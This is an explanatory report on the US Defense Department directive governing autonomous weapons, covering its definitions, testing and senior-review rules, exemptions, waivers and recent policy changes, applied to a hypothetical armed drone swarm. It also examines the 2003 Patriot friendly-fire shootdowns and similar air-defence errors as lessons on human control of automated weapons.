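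The directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons, though people often say it does. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) points out that US policy prohibits neither developing nor using them, "contrary to a number of news reports". Michael Horowitz, the official who presented the revision to reporters, said that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense (2023).

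The directive also does not require a human to be in the loop, the other rule wrongly attributed to it. The Congressional Research Service (2026) explained in March that a person has to assess the situation and decide to deploy the weapon, but the weapon can then operate autonomously. The Pentagon has added to the confusion. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, from June 2026, a defence official cites the directive as maintaining that a human operator has always been in the loop, although the word "loop" does not appear in the directive.

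### Who selected the target

The directive classifies weapons by whether an operator has selected the targets. A semi-autonomous weapon is "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets "without further intervention by an operator". If it is also designed to let the operator step in and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", it is an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. It still counts as autonomous, so adding a human supervisor does not by itself exempt a weapon from the review.

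The 2012 definition, which the Federation of American Scientists quoted when it came out, had "human operator" where the 2023 text has only "operator". The 2023 glossary defines an operator as a person, so the change did not allow software to fill that role.

The definition also doesn't depend on how sophisticated the software is. The Harpy, which compares radio signals with a stored list, is autonomous, while a drone that recognises vehicles, ranks the ones its operator has chosen and times its own attack is semi-autonomous. The directive does not cover cyber weapons, mines, unguided munitions, munitions that a person steers by hand, or vehicles without weapons.

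### What counts as appropriate judgment

The directive requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't define "appropriate". A 2018 US government paper, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, calls it a flexible term. The right level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon.

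The judgment covers how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and an officer can settle all of that well before it fires. Suppose an officer establishes that only enemy warships are in a stretch of sea, then launches a missile that picks one of them. The officer may have met the standard despite never having seen the target. Launching the same missile into a busy shipping lane probably would not meet it.

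Other provisions make the standard more specific. A weapon must complete its engagements within the time and area its commander and operator intended, and if it can't, it must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input". The controls must show trained operators which actions they control and which the machine controls, and how to switch functions on and off. Anyone who authorises or operates the weapon must take appropriate care and follow the law of war and the rules of engagement.

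The directive sets no minimum time for examining a target and no maximum number of targets per approval. At Fort Campbell, the swarm commander saw enemies only as icons. If the swarm were armed, that display might not satisfy the directive, because the controls are supposed to help operators make "informed and appropriate decisions", and a red symbol carries little information. A strict reviewer could reject the display, though a lenient one could accept it because the operator had a choice.

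### Testing without a pass mark

Semi-autonomous weapons must be tested too. They have to work as expected "in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries", meaning enemies who take practical countermeasures. Testers must also look for "unanticipated emergent behavior", a particular concern with swarms because a group of robots can do things that nobody programmed any one of them to do. When engineers change the software after the first operational tests, they have to check that its safety features still work. The military service that owns the weapon must keep watching for changes in its design or surroundings that require more testing.

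OFFSET labelled the enemies and involved no jamming, so it would have fallen far short of the directive's requirements. Anyone who wanted to arm the swarm would have had to develop target identification almost from scratch.

The directive gives no figure for how reliable a weapon must be. Its glossary defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and adds that the department does not have to reach the lowest possible risk by never firing. The directive leaves minimum thresholds to be set through work that the under secretary for research and engineering oversees. In the earlier example of a district with 20 fighters, half the flags were wrong, and a weapon that fired at everyone flagged would surely fail to meet any such threshold. Officials have to decide how much better it would need to be.

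There is some evidence that the Pentagon follows its own guidance unevenly. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, surveyed officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects and reported its findings in October 2026. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four of the 10 said their project's requirements did not match the department's principles for responsible AI. Three didn't know whether anyone would monitor their project continuously after deployment. The office that helps teach staff about these principles had filled three of its 10 positions.

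The sample is small, some of the projects were at an early stage, and not all of them were weapons. The principles also come from a separate memo. But the directive requires AI in weapons to be consistent with the department's responsible AI strategy and requires the same kind of monitoring, so the answers are not encouraging. The 2027 budget request is not encouraging either, because it would cut the Pentagon's independent testing office by two-thirds, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026).

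### Two rounds of approval

Autonomous weapons need a further review by senior officials unless they qualify for an exemption. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (the second-highest military officer) must approve the weapon before formal development begins. The weapon needs a second approval before the military fields it, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research and engineering.

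At the earlier stage, the officials must verify that the planned weapon will allow for human judgment and keep to the intended time and area, that its design accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets, and that a preliminary legal review is complete. At the later stage, they must verify that the services have demonstrated the controls and the training, finished the legal review, tested the weapon under realistic conditions, and shown that engineers can quickly reprogram it if it behaves in unintended ways.

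A weapon must go through both rounds of approval again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or likely countermeasures change so much that it falls outside what the officials approved. This rule is sensible for a missile that gets an upgrade every few years, but it is harder to apply to a swarm whose software changes every month, because someone has to decide when many small changes add up to a substantial one.

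The 2012 and 2023 versions of the directive differ more in procedure than in substance. Lawfare, a national security law site, describes the revision as mainly an effort to make the policy clearer. Scharre, who advised DARPA on URSA, told Breaking Defense that the 2012 text required a review without explaining how to start one. The 2023 text names an office to write to and sets up a working group to advise the reviewers. The Arms Control Association, which campaigns for limits on weapons, thought the clearer process seemed designed to get autonomous weapons into service faster. Both assessments can be right, since a company that knows what the reviewers want has a better chance of approval.

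It is difficult to tell how strict the reviewers are. DefenseScoop spent months asking the Pentagon how it was carrying out the new process, and in October 2023 *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* reported that the department was still saying little.

### The exemptions, and people as targets

Under the 2023 text, the senior review is unnecessary for four groups of weapons:

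- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to act as autonomous ones
- operator-supervised weapons that protect bases with people in them, or crewed ships, aircraft and vehicles, against certain attacks
- operator-supervised weapons that protect remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels on operations
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment

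The directive allows for speed mainly through its exemption for weapons that defend bases and crews. The exemption covers weapons "used to select and engage materiel targets for local defense" that are meant "to intercept attempted time-critical or saturation attacks". The glossary defines neither kind of attack. Presumably, a time-critical attack leaves too little time for a person to approve each shot, and a saturation attack sends more missiles or drones at once than a crew could handle one by one. The exemption removes only the senior review. An operator must still be able to stop the weapon, and the requirements to test it and allow for human judgment still apply.

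Both versions exclude weapons that select people as targets from this exemption, but the wording differs. In 2012 the exemption covered weapons that select and engage targets "with the exception of selecting humans as targets". The 2023 text replaces this phrase with "materiel targets", which means equipment. Neither version forbids a weapon to select people. A sentry gun that picked out intruders by itself would need the senior officials' approval. A piloted aircraft is also equipment, so a weapon can presumably stay within the exemption and still kill someone.

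The exemption for protecting uncrewed vehicles is new in the 2023 version, and it matters more for swarms. It is also limited to materiel targets, but the attack need not be time-critical or part of a saturation attack, and the defence need not be local. It could allow a supervised swarm over a town to destroy an anti-aircraft gun, which would probably kill the gun's crew even though they were not the target. The text doesn't specify how close the gun must be or whether it must have fired. On a broad reading, a commander could send drones towards the enemy's air defences and let them attack whatever was there as self-defence.

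### Four versions of the August 2020 exercise

These rules can determine what kind of weapon system an armed version of the swarm in DARPA's August 2020 exercise would have been. In this hypothetical version, the robots carry real weapons, the beacons are people, and the Pentagon wants to field the swarm for attacks on towns.

| What the operator does | Category | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Approves each target | Semi-autonomous | No, unless the swarm also has an autonomous mode |
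| Approves one defined group | Semi-autonomous if the group is a "specific target group", otherwise autonomous | No for a specific target group, otherwise yes |
| Watches while the swarm selects | Operator-supervised autonomous | Yes |
| Has no contact while the swarm selects | Autonomous | Yes |

The directive allows an operator to approve each target just by clicking on the software's suggestions, provided the operator keeps control of the decision to select. But the swarm must not also be able to select targets on its own. In Northrop Grumman's design, a robot that recognised an immediate danger on its way somewhere could engage it without an order. With live weapons, that would be an autonomous mode, and the whole swarm would need the senior review even if a person approved every other shot. The exemption for protecting uncrewed vehicles would not apply if the danger was a man with a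 rifle.

Whether the exemption applies is less clear when the software could select targets but standing orders forbid it. The exemption depends on how the department intends the weapon to function, so an order might be enough, which would matter for drones like the Altius. The directive requires commanders to get specific approval before modifying a weapon, or using it in a new way, if doing so would take it outside the exemptions.

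When an operator approves a group of targets, it matters how the group is defined. Five men on a roof whom a drone is filming at that moment would probably count as a specific target group. "All hostile people in the town" would not, because the glossary excludes any "general class of targets". An order to attack the fighters in the bank, from a commander who has seen two of them at a window, falls somewhere in between. The glossary's examples are a flight of aircraft, a formation of tanks and a flotilla of vessels. None is a group of people, which someone can join or leave by walking through a door.

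In August 2020 a commander may have ordered robots to secure a building and left them to neutralize each hostile tag they found inside. With armed robots, the same order would probably make the swarm autonomous, because the robots would select the targets within the place the commander had defined.

A swarm that selects targets while an operator watches needs the review because it attacks a town rather than defending anything, and its targets are people. Its makers would also have to show that the operator could intervene in time. Northrop Grumman's emergency channel would be a poor way to do this because it could only ground all the drones at once. The swarm would probably lose contact with its operator now and then in a town full of concrete, so reviewers would be wrong to approve it on the assumption that someone was always watching.

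Most people would call a swarm that selects its targets while out of contact a fully autonomous weapon. The directive lets the Pentagon field it if the required officials approve. The swarm is autonomous because it selects the targets itself, not because it has lost contact. If an operator picks out one fighter, the link fails, and the drone follows and attacks that same fighter, the weapon is still semi-autonomous. The 2012 text explicitly barred semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles from selecting new targets after losing contact. The 2023 text omits this rule, although a swarm designed to select new targets after losing contact would be autonomous by definition.

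### When the tanks scatter

The case of the tank formation that breaks up before the drones arrive is hard to classify because the operator did select a specific target group. Just Security argues that the repeated word "particular" in the glossary's examples could rule out targets as broad as "any armored vehicle", but that it does not show how narrowly the operator must define a group.

On one reading, the operator selected ten tanks, and they remain selected wherever they go. In practice, a drone that arrives twenty minutes later usually can't tell the tank it came for from another of the same model, unless a sensor has tracked that tank the whole time. On the other reading, the operator selected a formation, so the permission ended when the formation ceased to exist.

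The rule on homing missiles suggests a way to decide the case of the scattered tanks. Some homing missiles find their target only after launch, when the seeker switches on. The directive classes them as semi-autonomous if the troops who fire them follow procedures that "maximize the probability" that the seeker will find only what an operator has selected. For the tanks, this depends on what else is in the area. If reconnaissance has shown no other tanks for miles, a search will probably find only the original ten. Near a busy front, it may well find others, including friendly ones.

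This would make the same search semi-autonomous in an empty desert and autonomous on a crowded battlefield. That seems a reasonable guide for commanders, but the Pentagon has to decide whether to review a weapon years before anyone knows where the tanks will be. If the drones' software includes a routine for finding the members of a scattered group, it would be prudent to treat the routine as an autonomous mode and send the weapon for review.

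The limits on time and area offer some protection in either case. If the drones cannot finish the attack within them, they have to stop or request instructions. A cautious commander would set limits that expire when the formation breaks up. But a commander who expected the tanks to scatter could authorise an hour's search over fifty square kilometres, and the drones would stay within their limits throughout.

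### Where experiments stand

DARPA did not need a senior review for the real exercise because the robots were unarmed, and the directive doesn't apply to unarmed platforms. Even with live weapons, the agency could probably have gone ahead without one, because the directive requires reviews before formal development and before fielding. Large programs enter formal development at "Milestone B", when the Pentagon commits to engineering a product. Others enter it after a preliminary design review, once the technology has matured. DARPA usually stops at proof of concept, before either point. The exercise would not have counted as fielding either, because fielding means operational use "rather than testing, exercises, or experiments".

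So a research agency could let an armed swarm select and destroy old trucks on a test range before the senior officials had considered it. The rest of the directive would still apply, because it covers weapon design and testing throughout the department. The agency would have to design the swarm to allow for human judgment, with safeguards against tampering and clear controls.

This arrangement makes sense because the reviewers need evidence, and someone has to run experiments to produce it. But engineers make many of the important choices early, such as whether the software waits for an answer when it is unsure, and those choices may be expensive to change by the time the officials see the design. URSA's managers brought in ethicists before they hired engineers, but the senior review doesn't require anyone to do that.

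The definition of fielding applies however the department buys a weapon, and it expressly includes prototyping efforts. A company that wins the contest for software to command drone fleets could not avoid the review by calling its product a prototype once troops were using it in operations.

Whether such software is a weapon is disputed. CSIS's 2026 analysis *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon still thinks of the drone or missile as the weapon, although the software that commands a fleet may soon decide what to strike and when. It proposes extending the definition of a weapon to any "agent" whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction, but it also favours building such software faster.

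The existing text, read carefully, already does some of this. Suppose one company's software selects targets and sends them to another company's drones, which attack only those targets. The maker could call each drone semi-autonomous. But the glossary requires an operator, meaning a person, to have selected the targets, so the drones and software together form an autonomous weapon. The gap is more in the procedure, because each company sells only a part, and an official who looks at the parts separately may not notice that the combination needs a review. The proposed definition, read literally, could cover too much, including planning software that is several human decisions away from any attack. If officials had to review all such software, their reviews would probably not be thorough.

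### The waiver and the vague standard

Any of the under secretaries involved, or the vice chairman, may ask the deputy defence secretary to waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". The directive doesn't define urgent need or set an end date for waivers. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, has criticised this provision. Armies want new weapons most urgently in wartime, so the department is most likely to skip the review when it is about to use the weapon in battle.

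The waiver lifts only the need for senior approval and the reviewers' list of checks. The duties to test the weapon, design it for human judgment and review its legality also appear in other parts of the directive, which the waiver doesn't mention. When the Department of Defense released the 2023 text, it said that every weapon goes through extensive testing and oversight, and that the directive requires "something more" for autonomous ones. By that account, a waiver removes the extra layer and leaves the usual ones in place. This answers the worry about untested weapons, at least on paper, but it doesn't replace the judgment of three senior officials who don't need the program to succeed.

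Human Rights Watch also objects that "appropriate levels of human judgment" is vague. US officials reply that they left it vague on purpose. According to Just Security, the US mission to the United Nations explained in 2016 that the right level of judgment depends on the setting in which the weapon operates. They have a point, because a rule requiring that an operator have at least ten seconds for each target would make it impossible to defend a ship against a volley of missiles, and would be far too lax for an attack on a crowded apartment building.

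But how well a flexible standard works depends on how reviewers apply it, which outsiders can't see. Courts also apply vague words such as "reasonable", but they publish their decisions, so others gradually learn what the words mean. The Pentagon could do something similar by describing a few approved and rejected designs in general terms. Without such examples, a company has to guess what "appropriate" means for a drone swarm, and a critic can't show that the reviewers misapplied the standard.

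### An order to update it within 90 days

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered a new version of the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the defence secretary 90 days, which ended on 3 September, and required a review every year afterwards. The memorandum gives little indication of what should change. The update must account for the rapid progress of AI, respect the chain of command and fit the administration's wider policy. That policy is to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" but also to test AI rigorously and keep it controllable, so that people can monitor and correct it. People who want to abolish the senior review and people who want to strengthen it could both quote this policy in support. The only mention of human oversight is a complaint that foreign competitors neglect it.

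News searches up to 4 December 2026, three months after the deadline, found no report of a new directive. The Pentagon may have issued one without announcing it, or the new directive may be late. The 2023 version was still the latest public one. Meanwhile, by 30 November the department had approved the mission of its planned Autonomous Warfare Command, which according to Vincent is partly to "rapidly build and sustain" uncrewed forces.

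Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Hegseth in June to ask what was going into the revision. He told NOTUS that taking people out of these decisions makes it easier to kill, and so easier to go to war. Horowitz, by then out of government, was less worried because he trusted the military to insist on reliable weapons. Commanders have strong reasons not to want drones that crash or attack their own troops, but a weaker incentive to avoid killing the wrong people on the other side. Horowitz still thought Congress should write the human role in decisions to use force into law.

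### Targeting doctrine and the Pentagon's assurances

The Pentagon had already made an unannounced change to another document, its doctrine on joint targeting, which sets out how US forces decide what to attack. It approved the new version in April 2026. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report from June, quotes a new chapter on the future. The chapter contrasts current practice, in which a human in the loop initiates actions, with "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The doctrine suggests that the speed of war and progress by adversaries "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It also warns of "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines without supplying them.

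Asked about this, a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department "ensures that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. This doesn't strictly contradict the chapter, which describes a possible future rather than current practice. The assurance is also narrower than it sounds, because the official didn't define a critical operational decision. If that means the decision to launch a swarm, a human could be involved in the launch but not when the swarm picks its targets.

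The doctrine does not authorise any particular weapon. The phrase "initiates actions" could mean that software redirects a camera or proposes a target, neither of which needs senior review. If it means that software starts an attack while a person watches, the weapon is operator-supervised and needs both rounds of approval under the 2023 directive, unless a defensive exemption applies. The doctrine matters because planners and companies learn from it what the military expects to want. It also makes the missing update more important, because the senior review would be the main check on such weapons.

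### What Congress has to be told

Congress has not banned these weapons or written the senior review into law, but it has required the Pentagon to report on them. The Congressional Research Service lists three duties from successive annual defence acts:

- Under the act for 2024, the secretary must notify the defence committees within 30 days of any change to the directive, describe it and explain the reasons.
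- Under the act for 2025, the department must report every year until the end of 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.
- Under the act for 2026, it must notify Congress of any waiver.

The last of these partly addresses the criticism of the waiver, because the deputy secretary can no longer use the waiver without lawmakers finding out. The change doesn't let lawmakers stop the weapon, and the public may never learn that the waiver was used. If the Pentagon had quietly issued an update on the 3 September deadline, the committees should have known by early October.

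Some lawmakers want more than reports, partly because of the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic over autonomous weapons and surveillance. The Senate Armed Services Committee's defence bill for 2027, which the committee finished on 10 June, would put the review process and the standard of human judgment into law. According to Liang, it would also require that people be able to supervise and stop a weapon, and that the weapon keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The Pentagon would have to collect reports of failures and near misses in one place.

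These details would fill some of the gaps in the directive. For example, a record of why a drone chose a target would let investigators check whether the tank it hit belonged to the scattered formation. But the bill does not oppose autonomous weapons, and it calls on the department to "maximize uses" of the new technology. The bill's main effect on the review would be to stop the Pentagon from abolishing it in the next version of the directive.

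A House subcommittee raised concerns about software that shapes decisions before anyone fires. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* quotes its concern with systems for planning, target development and "engagement recommendation". The directive doesn't cover most of these systems because they are not weapons. But the full House committee's bill, as Liang describes it, is less specific than the Senate's. It would instruct the Pentagon to consider many of the same issues when it updates the directive, and largely let the department decide how to address them.

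## Automated air defence and the Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Supervised weapons that defend bases against time-critical attacks are exempt from the directive's senior review, and armies have used such weapons for decades. The US Army fielded one of them, the Patriot air defence system, in January 1984. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews shot down nine Iraqi missiles, a British attack jet and an American fighter. Britain and the United States investigated the two friendly-fire shootdowns, and much of what they found is public.

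### How Patriot divides the decision

A Patriot battery consists of a radar, missile launchers and a truck-mounted control station with a crew of three. An officer on one crew told the Department of Defense that the crew could have as little as 30 seconds to decide whether to engage. A ballistic missile flying at 1.5 kilometres a second would cover 45 kilometres in that time. When Iran attacked Al Udeid air base in Qatar in June 2025, the crews expected to have about two minutes, according to General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. If ten missiles arrive together, a crew that examines them one by one has between three and twelve seconds for each.

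The radar therefore detects an object, and the computer follows it as a "track" and classifies it, for example as an aircraft or a ballistic missile, before anyone decides whether to fire. The computer bases the classification on the object's flight path and other characteristics, including whether it answers an electronic "identification friend or foe" (IFF) query. The battery sends a coded radio signal, and a friendly aircraft's transponder should send back the right reply. No reply counts as a sign that the object is hostile, although a friendly aircraft's transponder may have broken.

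*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes Patriot's two operating modes. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises the engagement, so a human is in the loop. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, so the human is on the loop. Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s, calls automatic mode mostly all-or-nothing because it gives operators few chances to influence the software.

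The Army took Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system meant to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Safeguard was unlikely to encounter friendly aircraft at that height, and in a nuclear war its users would have accepted a high risk of error. Patriot works lower down, where there are many friendly aircraft, so the Army at first told crews not to use automatic mode. But intercepting a ballistic missile is too fast and complex for people to do manually, and in 1991 crews switched to automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles. Hawley says the apparent success made the Army complacent. He wrote a paper in 1992 warning of the risks, but it had no effect. By his account, the Army then shortened operators' training and staffed the crews with less experienced people.

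### A Tornado on the way home

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, two Royal Air Force Tornados were returning from Iraq to their base in Kuwait. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a Patriot battery detected the second one as it began to descend from about 18,000 feet. The battery's display showed the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, heading straight for the battery. The battery's crew sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and the rules of engagement allowed them to do so in self-defence. Their missile killed the Tornado's pilot and navigator instantly.

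By this account, the Patriot crew made the decision themselves and followed their rules, but they had almost nothing to check the computer's answer against. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and couldn't see the wider air traffic. They also lacked the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted IFF signal that all coalition aircraft used. They could send the encrypted Mode 4 query, but the Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably in its power supply, that its crew didn't know about. The Patriot crew therefore had enough time in that minute to approve an engagement, but received little new information that could have led them to refuse.

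The British board of inquiry thought the Tornado would probably have survived if the Patriot crew had waited to fire, because the computer would have reclassified it when its flight path changed. The crew couldn't have known that, and waiting might have killed them if the target had really been a missile.

### The F-16 that fired first

Patriot radars locked on to other pilots' aircraft too. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile Battery Fought Each Other* quotes the analyst Benjamin Lambeth on aircrews who took evasive action and radioed frantically for someone to make a Patriot battery break its lock.

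On 24 March a Patriot radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile, the type of weapon the crew in Kuwait had thought they were facing. It damaged the radar but hurt nobody, according to a military spokesman quoted in Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*. The pilot knew a radar was tracking him but not whose it was. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported that the battery he attacked was "believed to be an enemy". It is unclear how long he had to decide.

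It is also unclear whether the battery was about to shoot. The Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* describes the lock as preparation for firing. StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003) claims that the soldiers had taken cover from mortar fire and left the battery on automatic, in which case nobody was at the controls to stop it. The public accounts from the Army and the Defense Science Board don't mention this, so it is best treated as a rumour.

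### An order to get ready

After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted crews to check again before firing. According to Hawley, they had batteries put their launchers on standby but leave the software in automatic mode. The system could then fire only after someone returned a launcher to ready.

On 2 April two Navy F/A-18s were returning to their aircraft carrier when a Patriot battery reported one of them to its command centre as an Iraqi missile, and the centre classified it as a missile too. Seconds later another battery, closer to the front, also detected a missile and judged that it was heading for the battery and the troops under its protection. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) quotes US Central Command, the headquarters responsible for the war, as saying that these reports made the operators "increasingly confident". The command centre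 then ordered two missiles to be launched, which killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

Hawley gives a different account of the last step. He writes that the tactical director at the command centre said, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that the batteries should prepare. The director had forgotten, or never knew, that the batteries were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. Hawley also says radar interference had produced a false missile track. The interceptor flew towards it, switched on its seeker, found no missile and homed in on the F/A-18 instead.

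Hawley led the Army's study of human performance in the shootdowns, so his account deserves some weight, although he published it almost 14 years later. Central Command's summary, as the Post reported it, didn't explain how anyone had mistaken a jet for a much faster missile. If interference was the cause, the agreement between the batteries may have been weak evidence, since the same disturbance can mislead two radars. Neither account includes how much time the crews had.

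According to Hawley, the precaution that commanders added after the Tornado shootdown failed. A person had to act before Patriot could fire, but the action sounded like a preparation, and the person who took it may not have known that it was a decision to engage.

### What the investigators blamed

Central Command attributed the Tornado's loss to its failed transponder. It found that the Patriot crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and without negligence, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board also listed the transponder as a cause but spread the blame much more widely.

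The Patriot software had to recognise anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, so its classification criteria were very broad, and an ordinary descent towards an airfield met them. The board thought the Army should have narrowed them to the missiles that Iraq was known to have. It also found that the rules of engagement offered too little protection against such a mistake by the computer. The Patriot crew had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, with little practice in spotting false alarms. The people who planned the Tornado's route home hadn't allowed for the positions of the Patriot batteries. The procedure for aircraft with broken transponders didn't help the Tornado's crew, because they thought theirs was working.

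The Defense Science Board examined all three incidents. Its full report is classified, but the board acknowledged in its public summary that the data often didn't allow it to determine exact causes. It found that Mode 4 IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and was "puzzled" that nobody had fixed it. Patriot batteries, radar aircraft and warships also shared far less information than people assumed, so a battery could be "very much alone". The board criticised Patriot's operating method, which was largely automatic and suited to heavy missile attacks. But in 30 days of war, Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties.

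With so many friendly aircraft in the air, even a very low error rate was dangerous, as in the earlier example of fighters and bystanders. If each of 60 Patriot units had observed every sortie once, there would have been about 2.5 million observations, and two wrongful shootdowns would be an error rate of less than one per million. But US units carried out only 11 engagements, and two of them, or 18 percent, were against friendly aircraft. The second figure is more useful to an operator deciding whether to believe a missile symbol.

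*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a study of how well the Army had fitted the system to its users, reports that operational tests had shown Patriot misclassifying tracks before the shootdowns. That information never reached the operators' training. The Army's board of inquiry criticised the training as "rote drills" and concluded that it was not enough for so lethal a system.

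Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre after the war, asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep operators alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley doubts that anyone can do this reliably. People are bad at monitoring a machine that is nearly always right and stepping in at the right moment, and he says he is no longer sure what adequate training for that job would be. He thinks an automated weapon with an inadequately trained crew is fully automated in practice, whatever its operators are allowed to do. The West Point cadets who resisted bad advice from an AI could look at a picture of the aircraft, whereas Patriot crews had only a symbol.

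### Nine intercepts

The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) reports that Patriot destroyed all nine of the Iraqi ballistic missiles it engaged. The Defense Science Board counted eight of the intercepts as successes and the ninth as a probable success. None of the attacking missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. Patriot very likely saved lives, though nobody can say how many.

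In *Patriot Hype, Patriot Reality* (2003), Victoria Samson of the Center for Defense Information, a think tank, objected that the Army's report documented 23 Iraqi missile launches. One of the missiles not counted in the nine blew itself up soon after launch. The Defense Science Board says the nine were all the ballistic missiles that threatened areas Patriot had orders to defend, so the other launches don't show that Patriot missed anything. But "nine out of nine" describes how well Patriot hit what it shot at, not what share of all the Iraqi missiles it stopped.

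These missiles were also fairly slow and did not break up in flight as the Scuds had in 1991. The attack on Al Udeid was a harder test, and Caine believed it was the largest Patriot engagement in American history. The Pentagon later acknowledged that one ballistic missile had hit the base (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *Iranian Ballistic Missile Hit US Air Base in Qatar in June*).

Even Hawley, who warned against relying on automatic mode, thinks a high level of automation is clearly necessary when many ballistic missiles arrive at once. An operator who insists on checking each missile may let some through. Hawley therefore considers both too little and too much trust in the machine dangerous.

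### More human control, at a price

After the F/A-18 shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot crews from engaging anything, even in self-defence, without its specific permission. Ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for crews to ask, so in Hawley's view this practically took Patriot out of the war. The rule could have done great harm if Iraq had kept firing, but no more Iraqi missiles came. Similar restrictions were still in force when Hawley wrote in 2017.

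The Army also gave crews more information by adding satellite radios at battalion command posts and improving the software that identifies and classifies tracks. It taught operators to question the computer's classification and trained them on situations like those of 2003. The British board's reviewing officer recommended that every aircraft check its IFF with a controller after take-off, and that engineers modify the Tornado to warn its crew whenever the IFF failed.

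The Defense Science Board wanted the whole system to give operators more oversight and control. By 2017 the Army had added checks before an engagement, but Hawley says it hadn't lengthened training much, and operators still didn't stay in the job long enough to become expert. Errors like those of 2003 still appeared in tests of new software, especially when events departed from the script.

### The Vincennes, where the computer was mostly right

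On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner bound for Dubai, and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system tracked aircraft automatically, but the captain decided to fire. The US Navy's investigation found that Aegis had recorded the airliner climbing and sending a civilian identification (IFF) code, but crew members had reported an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards the ship.

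The crew of the Vincennes was under great pressure. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats, the airliner did not answer radio warnings, and it had been in the air for only about seven minutes when the missiles hit. One operator had also picked up a military IFF code, apparently from another aircraft at the airport. But the altitude readings alone should have made the crew doubt the report that a fighter was diving.

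The Tornado was lost for nearly the opposite reason, because the computer was wrong and the crew believed it. Other cases also make it hard to blame automation alone. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air defence systems, discusses Flight 655 and Patriot alongside a Malaysian airliner lost in 2014 and a Ukrainian one lost in 2020. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired on a Navy F/A-18 that its crew had mistaken for an anti-ship missile, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* reports that the Navy blamed a lack of joint training and crew members who didn't challenge the error forcefully enough, and that calls to cease fire went unheard or ignored.

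In March 2026 Kuwaiti forces mistakenly shot down three American F-15Es, whose crews all survived. US Central Command first attributed the losses to "air defenses", which might suggest another Patriot error. But Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* soon reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the suspect was at least one Kuwaiti fighter, which would have had a pilot aboard.

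These cases show only that neither a nominal human decision nor automation prevented the errors. A person's approval could have helped the Tornado if the Patriot crew had had an independent source of information, such as a data link to the rest of the air defence network. Such information was already available on the Vincennes, where a crew member or a program might have helped by making the captain notice it before he fired.

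### From controlled airspace to a town

Patriot's record applies only partly to armed swarms in towns, because identifying targets is easier in air defence. Patriot has to distinguish a few kinds of object, such as aircraft, drones and missiles, which differ in speed and flight path. A swarm would have to tell a combatant from a shopkeeper with a rifle, though both walk at about the same speed.

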